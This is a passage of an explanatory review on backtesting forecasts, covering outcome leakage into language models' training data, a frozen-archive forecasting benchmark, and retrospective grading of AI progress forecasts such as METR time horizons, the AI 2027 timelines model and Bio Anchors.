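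They also show why a little leakage matters so much. Let H be the forecast that the model would make without leaked information and Y the outcome, 1 or 0. If leakage pulls the forecast a fraction w of the way to the outcome, the new forecast is (1 − w)H + wY. The remaining error is (1 − w)(H − Y), so the Brier score falls from (H − Y)² to (1 − w)²(H − Y)². The improvement is:

(H − Y)² × w(2 − w)

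The table shows this for an event that happens after an honest forecast of 30%.

| Pull toward the outcome (w) | Forecast | Brier score | Share of the maximum improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 0.49 | 0% |
| 0.1 | 37% | 0.40 | 19% |
| 0.3 | 51% | 0.24 | 51% |
| 0.5 | 65% | 0.12 | 75% |
| 1 | 100% | 0 | 100% |

If memory of the outcome moves a forecast halfway towards it, the squared error falls by three-quarters, because halving an error quarters its square. Memory improves the score less when the outcome was unsurprising. If the forecast would have been 90% without memory, and the event happened, even perfect memory could have improved the score by only 0.01.

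Zhang and Stadie offer two ways to measure leakage, both of which need information from outside the backtest. One is to check whether error jumps at a known cutoff. A sudden rise there points to leakage, because memorized answers stop at the cutoff, while legitimate knowledge should fade gradually as questions get later. This method measures leakage only near the cutoff, and it requires the cutoff date to be about right.

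The other way to estimate leakage uses a comparison model that can't have seen the answers. Suppose the audited model's Brier score rises from 0.15 to 0.20 across the cutoff, while the comparison model's rises from 0.19 to 0.21. The extra rise of 0.03 is the estimated leakage, and adding it back gives the audited model a corrected score of 0.18 on the earlier questions. The comparison model doesn't have to be as good, but its legitimate knowledge must fade at the same rate. A model too weak to benefit from recent information makes leakage look larger than it is. When Zhang and Stadie used the old GPT-3.5-Turbo as the comparison for a Qwen model, the estimate rose to 0.055, but with a better-matched model it was not significantly above zero.

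To test whether these methods work, researchers planted leaks in a model's training data. They trained two copies of a Qwen model on 95 million tokens of text each, including articles about 988 forecasting questions. Only the first copy's articles gave the outcomes. One article giving the outcome improved the Brier score by about 0.01, and 64 articles improved it by 0.063. The first copy's scores jumped by 0.052 at the planted cutoff, compared with 0.012 for the second copy, but the true average gain per question was only 0.024. Most of the planted outcomes were "no", so the first copy had learned to lean toward "no", which worsened its forecasts on questions after the cutoff and widened the jump.

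Zhang and Stadie found evidence of leakage in only one leading model, GPT-5.5. Its scores jumped by 0.078 at its December 2025 cutoff when compared with forecasts that earlier GPT models had made in real time. Only 60 of the questions came from before the cutoff, and a comparison with other companies' models gave a smaller, non-significant jump of 0.034. The 0.078 jump is good evidence of some leakage, but the true gain per question could be well below that. They found no significant jump for three other leading models at their own cutoffs, although the test could easily have missed leakage below about 0.05.

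### A backtest with a frozen archive

In *HINDCAST*, Ye, Dineen and colleagues (2026) tried to stop later information from leaking through search. They collected 18.3 million Reddit posts and comments from January 2024 to January 2026, saved as captured, and let models search only those written before each forecast origin. The questions came from 216 resolved markets on Polymarket, a site where people bet on events. All nine models tested predated the period the questions covered, so they shouldn't have memorized the answers.

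Searching the archive improved the Brier score of eight of the nine models. Qwen3-32B had the best result, going from 0.234 to 0.179. Six models beat a constant forecast of 50% with the archive, up from three without it. On entertainment questions, searching made forecasts worse overall. Most of these questions were about whether a song would reach number one, and the models treated fans' excitement as evidence that it would.

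However, Ye and colleagues used the outcomes to choose the questions. They had a language model rate how strongly the archive supported each market's actual outcome, and kept only markets with a strong rating. A forecaster at the origin couldn't have known which markets would qualify. The filter tends to remove questions on which Reddit had no useful information or was misleading, where searching would help least. The improvement in eight models therefore probably overstates the benefit of searching on an ordinary set of questions. Ye and colleagues could have selected markets by how much Reddit discussed them, without checking which side the discussion supported.

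Ye and colleagues also set each forecast's origin at the day before the market closed, or at 31 January 2026, when their archive ended, if the market closed later. Forecasting one day ahead would be a very easy test in many cases, but most markets closed after the archive ended, so most forecasts start from 31 January, and the median gap to closing was 23 days. The results provide little evidence about longer horizons, and because most forecasts start from the same day, they could partly reflect what Reddit users happened to be discussing that month. When the researchers moved the origin earlier in each market's life for two of the models, the benefit of searching stayed about the same, which is somewhat reassuring.

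### A checklist for reading a backtest

- **Trials:** How many methods and settings did the tester try, including those that the write-up leaves out?
- **Final test:** Did the tester fix the method before looking at the last period of data, and score it there only once?
- **Data:** Are these the figures that people had at the forecast origin, or later revisions? Do they include the firms and products that failed?
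- **Questions:** Could someone have asked them at the origin, and could each have been settled either way by the time of the test?
- **Memory:** If the forecaster is a language model, did the outcomes occur after its release? If not, how did the tester measure leakage?
- **Search:** Could the forecaster reach live web pages, or only an archive saved before the origin?
- **Baseline:** Did the method beat a sensible simple forecast, and over how many separate periods?

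## Testing AI trend extrapolations and timelines models against what happened

Most quantitative forecasts of AI progress are only a few years old, so there are few outcomes to score them against. Researchers have backtested some methods and graded some forecasts that were published in advance. They have also re-run old models with corrected inputs, which can show where a forecast went wrong but can't score it if the predicted event is still in the future.

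### Benchmark scores

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) backtested six ways of forecasting how the best language models will score on standard tests, or benchmarks. Two fit an S-shaped curve directly to past scores, using either a model's release date or the computing power used to train it. The other four first forecast a measure of general ability, then convert it into a benchmark score. That measure is either the Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare two models' answers and pick the better one, or a single number that summarizes a model's results across many benchmarks.

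They sorted 38 models by release date into four groups of about equal size. They then tested each method on the second, third and fourth groups in turn, using an expanding window, so each test drew on all the earlier groups. Predicting from release date alone gave an RMSE of 12.5 percentage points. Using Elo ratings as an intermediate step reduced this to 9.5, and using the summary score instead reduced it to 8.2.

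This is a true backtest, but a small one. Each group has only nine or ten models, and the errors count only frontier models (those that no earlier model had outscored). Pimpale and colleagues warn that this makes the errors noisier. The gap between 8.2 and 9.5 could easily be due to chance. The six methods don't include a no-change forecast, so the test ranks them but doesn't show how much skill any of them has.

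They then used the Elo method, because nearly all leading models have an Elo rating, to forecast scores for January 2026. For SWE-Bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix real bugs in open-source software, they forecast 54% with simple tools and 87% with the best available ones. For Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, they forecast 55% and 66%. Checking these forecasts against the actual scores is retrospective grading, with a horizon of 11 months.

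In November 2025 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 80.9% on SWE-Bench Verified, among the highest scores by that date. With only basic tools, the same model scored about 74% on the benchmark's public leaderboard. The 87% forecast for models with better tools was about six points too high, and the 54% forecast for models with basic tools was about 20 points too low. In the data behind the forecasts, better tools had raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score from about 33% to 62%, and the method assumed that a large gap would remain, but it shrank to about seven points. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their forecasts might be too conservative because they ignored the gains from letting models reason for longer.

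The Cybench forecast of 66% is harder to grade. Anthropic reported a score of 76.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in autumn 2025, but it counted a task as solved if any of ten attempts succeeded, so this score doesn't show whether the forecast was too low.

### METR's time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures ability by the length of the tasks that a model can do. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, assembled 170 tasks that take people between one second and 30 hours, and timed skilled people on most of them. For each model, they then fitted this curve:

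p = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here p is the chance that the model completes a task, t is the time the task takes a person, and β sets how steeply p falls as tasks get longer. The function σ turns any number into a probability and equals 50% at zero. A model therefore has a 50% chance of completing a task of length h, its time horizon. Kwa and colleagues found that the longest time horizon had doubled every 207 days (about seven months) since 2019, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days.

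In March 2025 the longest time horizon was about an hour. Doubling every seven months would have raised it to about 7 hours by November 2026, and doubling every four months to about 32 hours. That November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported time horizons of up to 27 hours. Even the shortest doubling time in the 2025 interval would have given only about 13 hours. The interval allowed for chance in the choice of tasks and in the models' attempts at them, but not for a change in the trend.

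The comparison is rough because METR (2026) revised its task set in January, and the 27-hour figure comes from newer, harder tasks. Joining the old starting point to the new endpoint implies a doubling time of 4.2 months, whereas Kinniment and colleagues estimate 3.6. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that doubling times change by less than 10% when the human timings are treated differently. The time horizons are much less certain, because a systematic error in the timings could shift them by a factor of 2.3. If such an error affected only the new tasks, the true figure could be 12 hours instead of 27. The seven-month forecast would still be too low, but the four-month forecast would be far too high.

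#### Choosing the window

In March 2025, a forecaster would have had to rely on roughly the last year of data to predict a four-month doubling time. *METR Time Horizons* notes that the early estimate of a faster trend rested on six data points. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) gave doubling times of about 135 days for 2025, 185 for 2024 and 210 for the whole history. A forecaster could reasonably have used any of the three.

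Longer windows reduced the errors for the technology costs that Farmer and Lafond studied, but here a short window did better because the trend changed. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found a clear acceleration in several measures around the release of the first reasoning models in 2024, which gave forecasters a reason to trust recent data more. But this is one episode, and anyone who picks the short window now already knows that it did better. *METR Time Horizons* predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027. If it does, forecasts from a short window will start to be too high. The 3.6-month estimate shows no sign of a slowdown yet.

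Forecasts that people made in advance are better evidence. In January 2026, when the longest time horizon was about five hours, Cotra forecast 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th of 40 (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours, but Cotra went higher in case the recent acceleration was real. By March a new model had reached about 12 hours (95% interval 5.3 to 66), and Cotra thought the forecast was much too low and guessed over 100 hours by December. The horizon reported in November was 27 hours, so the January forecast looks better than the revision, although the change of tasks makes this an imperfect test of either.

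Most other forecasters also underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, graded forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters (people with excellent records on geopolitical questions) were among those who underestimated it most. AI experts underestimated it less, and AI company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd's own "continuation of trend" figures for the end of 2026 were also too low. These forecasts all cover the same short period, so these underestimates don't show that the next forecasts will also be too low.

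#### Curves that fit equally well

*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fitted four curves for the growth of AI ability to METR's data. The straight line means the time horizon doubles at a constant rate, the quadratic and power-law curves grow faster, and the saturating curve levels off. All four fit about equally well, but they give very different dates for when models will have a 50% chance of completing much longer tasks.

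| Curve | Tasks that take a person one month | Tasks that take a person 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 | July 2032 |
| Quadratic | November 2027 | December 2029 |
| Power law | January 2028 | June 2030 |
| Saturating | Almost never | Almost never |

A METR researcher replied that the curves would probably differ more in how well they fit if the data went back to 2019. Adding the older AI models hardly changed the result, though none of the smooth curves fit the bend in the trend around 2024 well. The comparison also used a leave-one-out score, which tests how well a curve predicts each observation when fitted to all the others, including later ones. This measures how well a curve fills gaps more than how well it forecasts. Rolling origins would be a fairer test, but the curves for the early origins would be fitted to only a handful of AI models.

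Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, questions whether multiplying the time horizon by the same factor always represents the same amount of progress. Across 228 tasks, those that take a person 30 minutes were barely harder for AI than those that take 2 minutes. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. This could have exaggerated progress in the years when models were crossing the easier range, but it can't explain the rapid growth since March 2025, when the best models were already past 30 minutes.

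How well the measure reflects real work is also disputed. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares extrapolated time horizons at 80% success with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. The extrapolations are 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Kwa and colleagues had already found that models do worse on "messier" tasks, although performance on those was improving at a similar rate. Naam's comparison is a good reason not to read 27 hours as the length of job that a company can hand over to an AI, but it doesn't show that the extrapolations are inaccurate on METR's own tasks.

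### The AI 2027 timelines model

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI becomes superintelligent during 2027. An accompanying timelines model forecast when AI would become a "superhuman coder", able to do an AI researcher's job 30 times as fast and 30 times as cheaply as a person. One version of the model extends METR's time horizon at 80% success from 15 minutes to a length that the forecasters consider sufficient for a superhuman coder. They gave about 40% probability to a constant doubling time and about 40% to each doubling taking 10% less time than the one before.

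On this second curve, the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the next 4.05 and the next about 3.6. The total time for n doublings, in months, is:

4.5 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ)/(1 − 0.9) = 45 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ)

This never exceeds 45, however many doublings there are, so the curve fits infinitely many doublings into 45 months. After t months the time horizon is:

H(t) = 15 minutes × (1 − t/45)^(−6.58)

It reaches about 340 hours after 30 months and becomes infinite at 45 months. If every doubling took 4.5 months, it would be about 25 hours after 30 months.

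titotal, in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, points out that the starting level makes no difference to the date of infinity. A model that started at 15 nanoseconds would need about 36 doublings to reach 15 minutes. That would take 44 months, and the curve would cover everything from 15 minutes to infinity in the last month. titotal, a computational physicist, accepts that such a curve could still be a fair approximation over a short period, and the timelines model stops using it once AI reaches the required level. The stronger objection is that the 10% figure has a huge effect on the forecast, while the original model gave little justification for it and treated it as certain.

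#### Comparing the curve with past data

titotal also ran the model backwards. The model includes a further speed-up, on both curves, as AI helps with AI research. Run back to 2022, it implied that algorithmic research then went at about 0.6 times its baseline speed, compared with about 1.1 times at the start of the forecast. One of the forecasters, Nikola Jurkovic, had estimated that AI tools had sped up this research by only 3–30%. With the speed-up included, the accelerating curve did not match METR's past data at all, and the supposedly constant-doubling curve matched only loosely.

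This is a consistency check rather than a backtest, because titotal started from the 2025 settings instead of putting the model at an earlier forecast origin. The result is still damaging, since anyone relying on a curve that can't reproduce the years just before its starting point needs a good argument for why the next few will be different. Refitting the curve to the data fixes the mismatch, but the forecast then depends heavily on which type of curve is chosen. titotal's refitted curve and a different accelerating curve matched the 11 data points equally well, yet by 2030 the first gives an infinite time horizon and the second gives a time horizon of a few months.

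Eli Lifland, one of the model's authors, checked the critique for factual errors. Lifland agreed to drop one argument for acceleration and accepted that a widely shared graph did not represent the model. An updated version treats the 10% figure as uncertain. But Lifland still disagreed with titotal about method, and the authors said they preferred another version of the model, which begins with a benchmark of AI research tasks. titotal replies that this version later uses the same time horizon curves, and that its code takes the date for mastering the benchmark from the forecasters' judgement rather than from the fitted benchmark data.

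Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026) that forecasting from time horizons has "huge weaknesses", partly because people disagree so much about whether growth will be faster than exponential. They added methods based on revenue and on how much AI speeds up programmers.

METR's time horizons at 80% success have been about four to seven times shorter than those at 50%. If that still holds, the 27-hour horizon at 50% reported in November 2026 corresponds to between four and seven hours at 80%. Twenty months from the start, a constant 4.5-month doubling gives 5.4 hours and the accelerating curve gives 12, before any speed-up from AI research. The constant rate is closer to this estimate, but the check is rough, because a change of tasks could easily produce a twofold difference.

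#### Grading the scenario

The authors have also graded the scenario itself, but this doesn't directly test the timelines model. The scenario was faster than any of their median forecasts, so slower progress in reality doesn't mean those medians were wrong.

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that rate, the progress the scenario predicts for six months would take about nine. The estimate depends on how they combine the predictions: averaging by category gives 58–66%, while individual predictions have a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. They prefer the lower figures. An update using data up to July raised the estimate to about 75%.

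Their own dates have moved both earlier and later. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for AI that could replace a company's programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because new models had stayed on METR's faster trend. In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would likely arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down.

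The main reason was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculate that this puts the speed-up from AI five months ahead of the scenario. The 75% grade covers a range of published measures, while METR's estimate concerns one company's research, so the two don't contradict each other. Outsiders can't properly check METR's estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The new forecast can't be graded until 2027 or later.

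### Bio Anchors and Davidson's model

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors" forecast when developers could afford enough computation to train AI that matches human abilities. Cotra estimated the amount required from comparisons such as the computation done by a human brain. She also projected the growth of effective compute, the computation available for training multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. Her median date was in the early 2050s. In 2023 Tom Davidson added the effect of AI speeding up AI research, which brought the date forward to about 2043.

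Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* compares their assumptions with later estimates. Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow about 3.6-fold a year, but Epoch AI's data put the growth at 10.7-fold. The difference matters a great deal over many years. If training human-level AI took a trillion times more effective compute than was available in 2020, it would take about 22 years to get there at the slower rate and 12 at the faster one. (The actual models are more elaborate.)

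The growth assumptions were published, so they can be checked. The forecasts for spending on AI and the price of computation were close. The forecast for algorithmic progress was far too low, at about 1.3-fold a year compared with 3-fold in the later estimate, and this accounts for roughly three-quarters of the gap in growth on a logarithmic scale. Cotra had relied mainly on a study of image recognition in which the computation needed for a fixed result halved every 16 months, or about 1.7-fold progress a year. Cotra then assumed that progress toward human-level AI would be slower, and acknowledged that this part of the model had received the least research.

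In 2025 John Crox re-ran Davidson's model with newer inputs and got a date of about 2030. Epoch AI's growth figures, to which Astral Codex Ten attributes the change, explain only about half of it. The version of the model that Crox used originally gave a date of about 2040, and the new growth rates moved it to late 2034. Crox also lowered the computation needed for full automation from 10³⁶ operations to 2 × 10³², based on a judgement that AI systems from 2024 could already automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks. Together the two changes moved the date to late 2028. The date of about 2030 is the mean of Crox's scenarios, which ranged from 2026 to 2035.

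The re-run shows that the growth assumptions were an important error, since correcting them alone moves the date by more than five years, but the rest of the model could still be wrong. A model with the wrong computation requirement, or the wrong account of how AI speeds up research, could also give 2030 once its growth rate was corrected. Meese and Rogoff also gave their exchange-rate models the true inputs, but they could then compare the results with actual exchange rates, whereas nobody can yet compare 2030 with the actual date of full automation. Astral Codex Ten notes that 2030 matches current opinion, but current opinion is another forecast based on much of the same evidence.

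The computation requirement is still the hardest input to check. In November 2026, Davidson moved strongly towards shorter timelines after concluding that AI was already much better at AI research than expected (*Updates from METR report*, 2026). Davidson was less sure that automating the research would set off an accelerating feedback loop, because a shortage of computing power for experiments could still slow it down.
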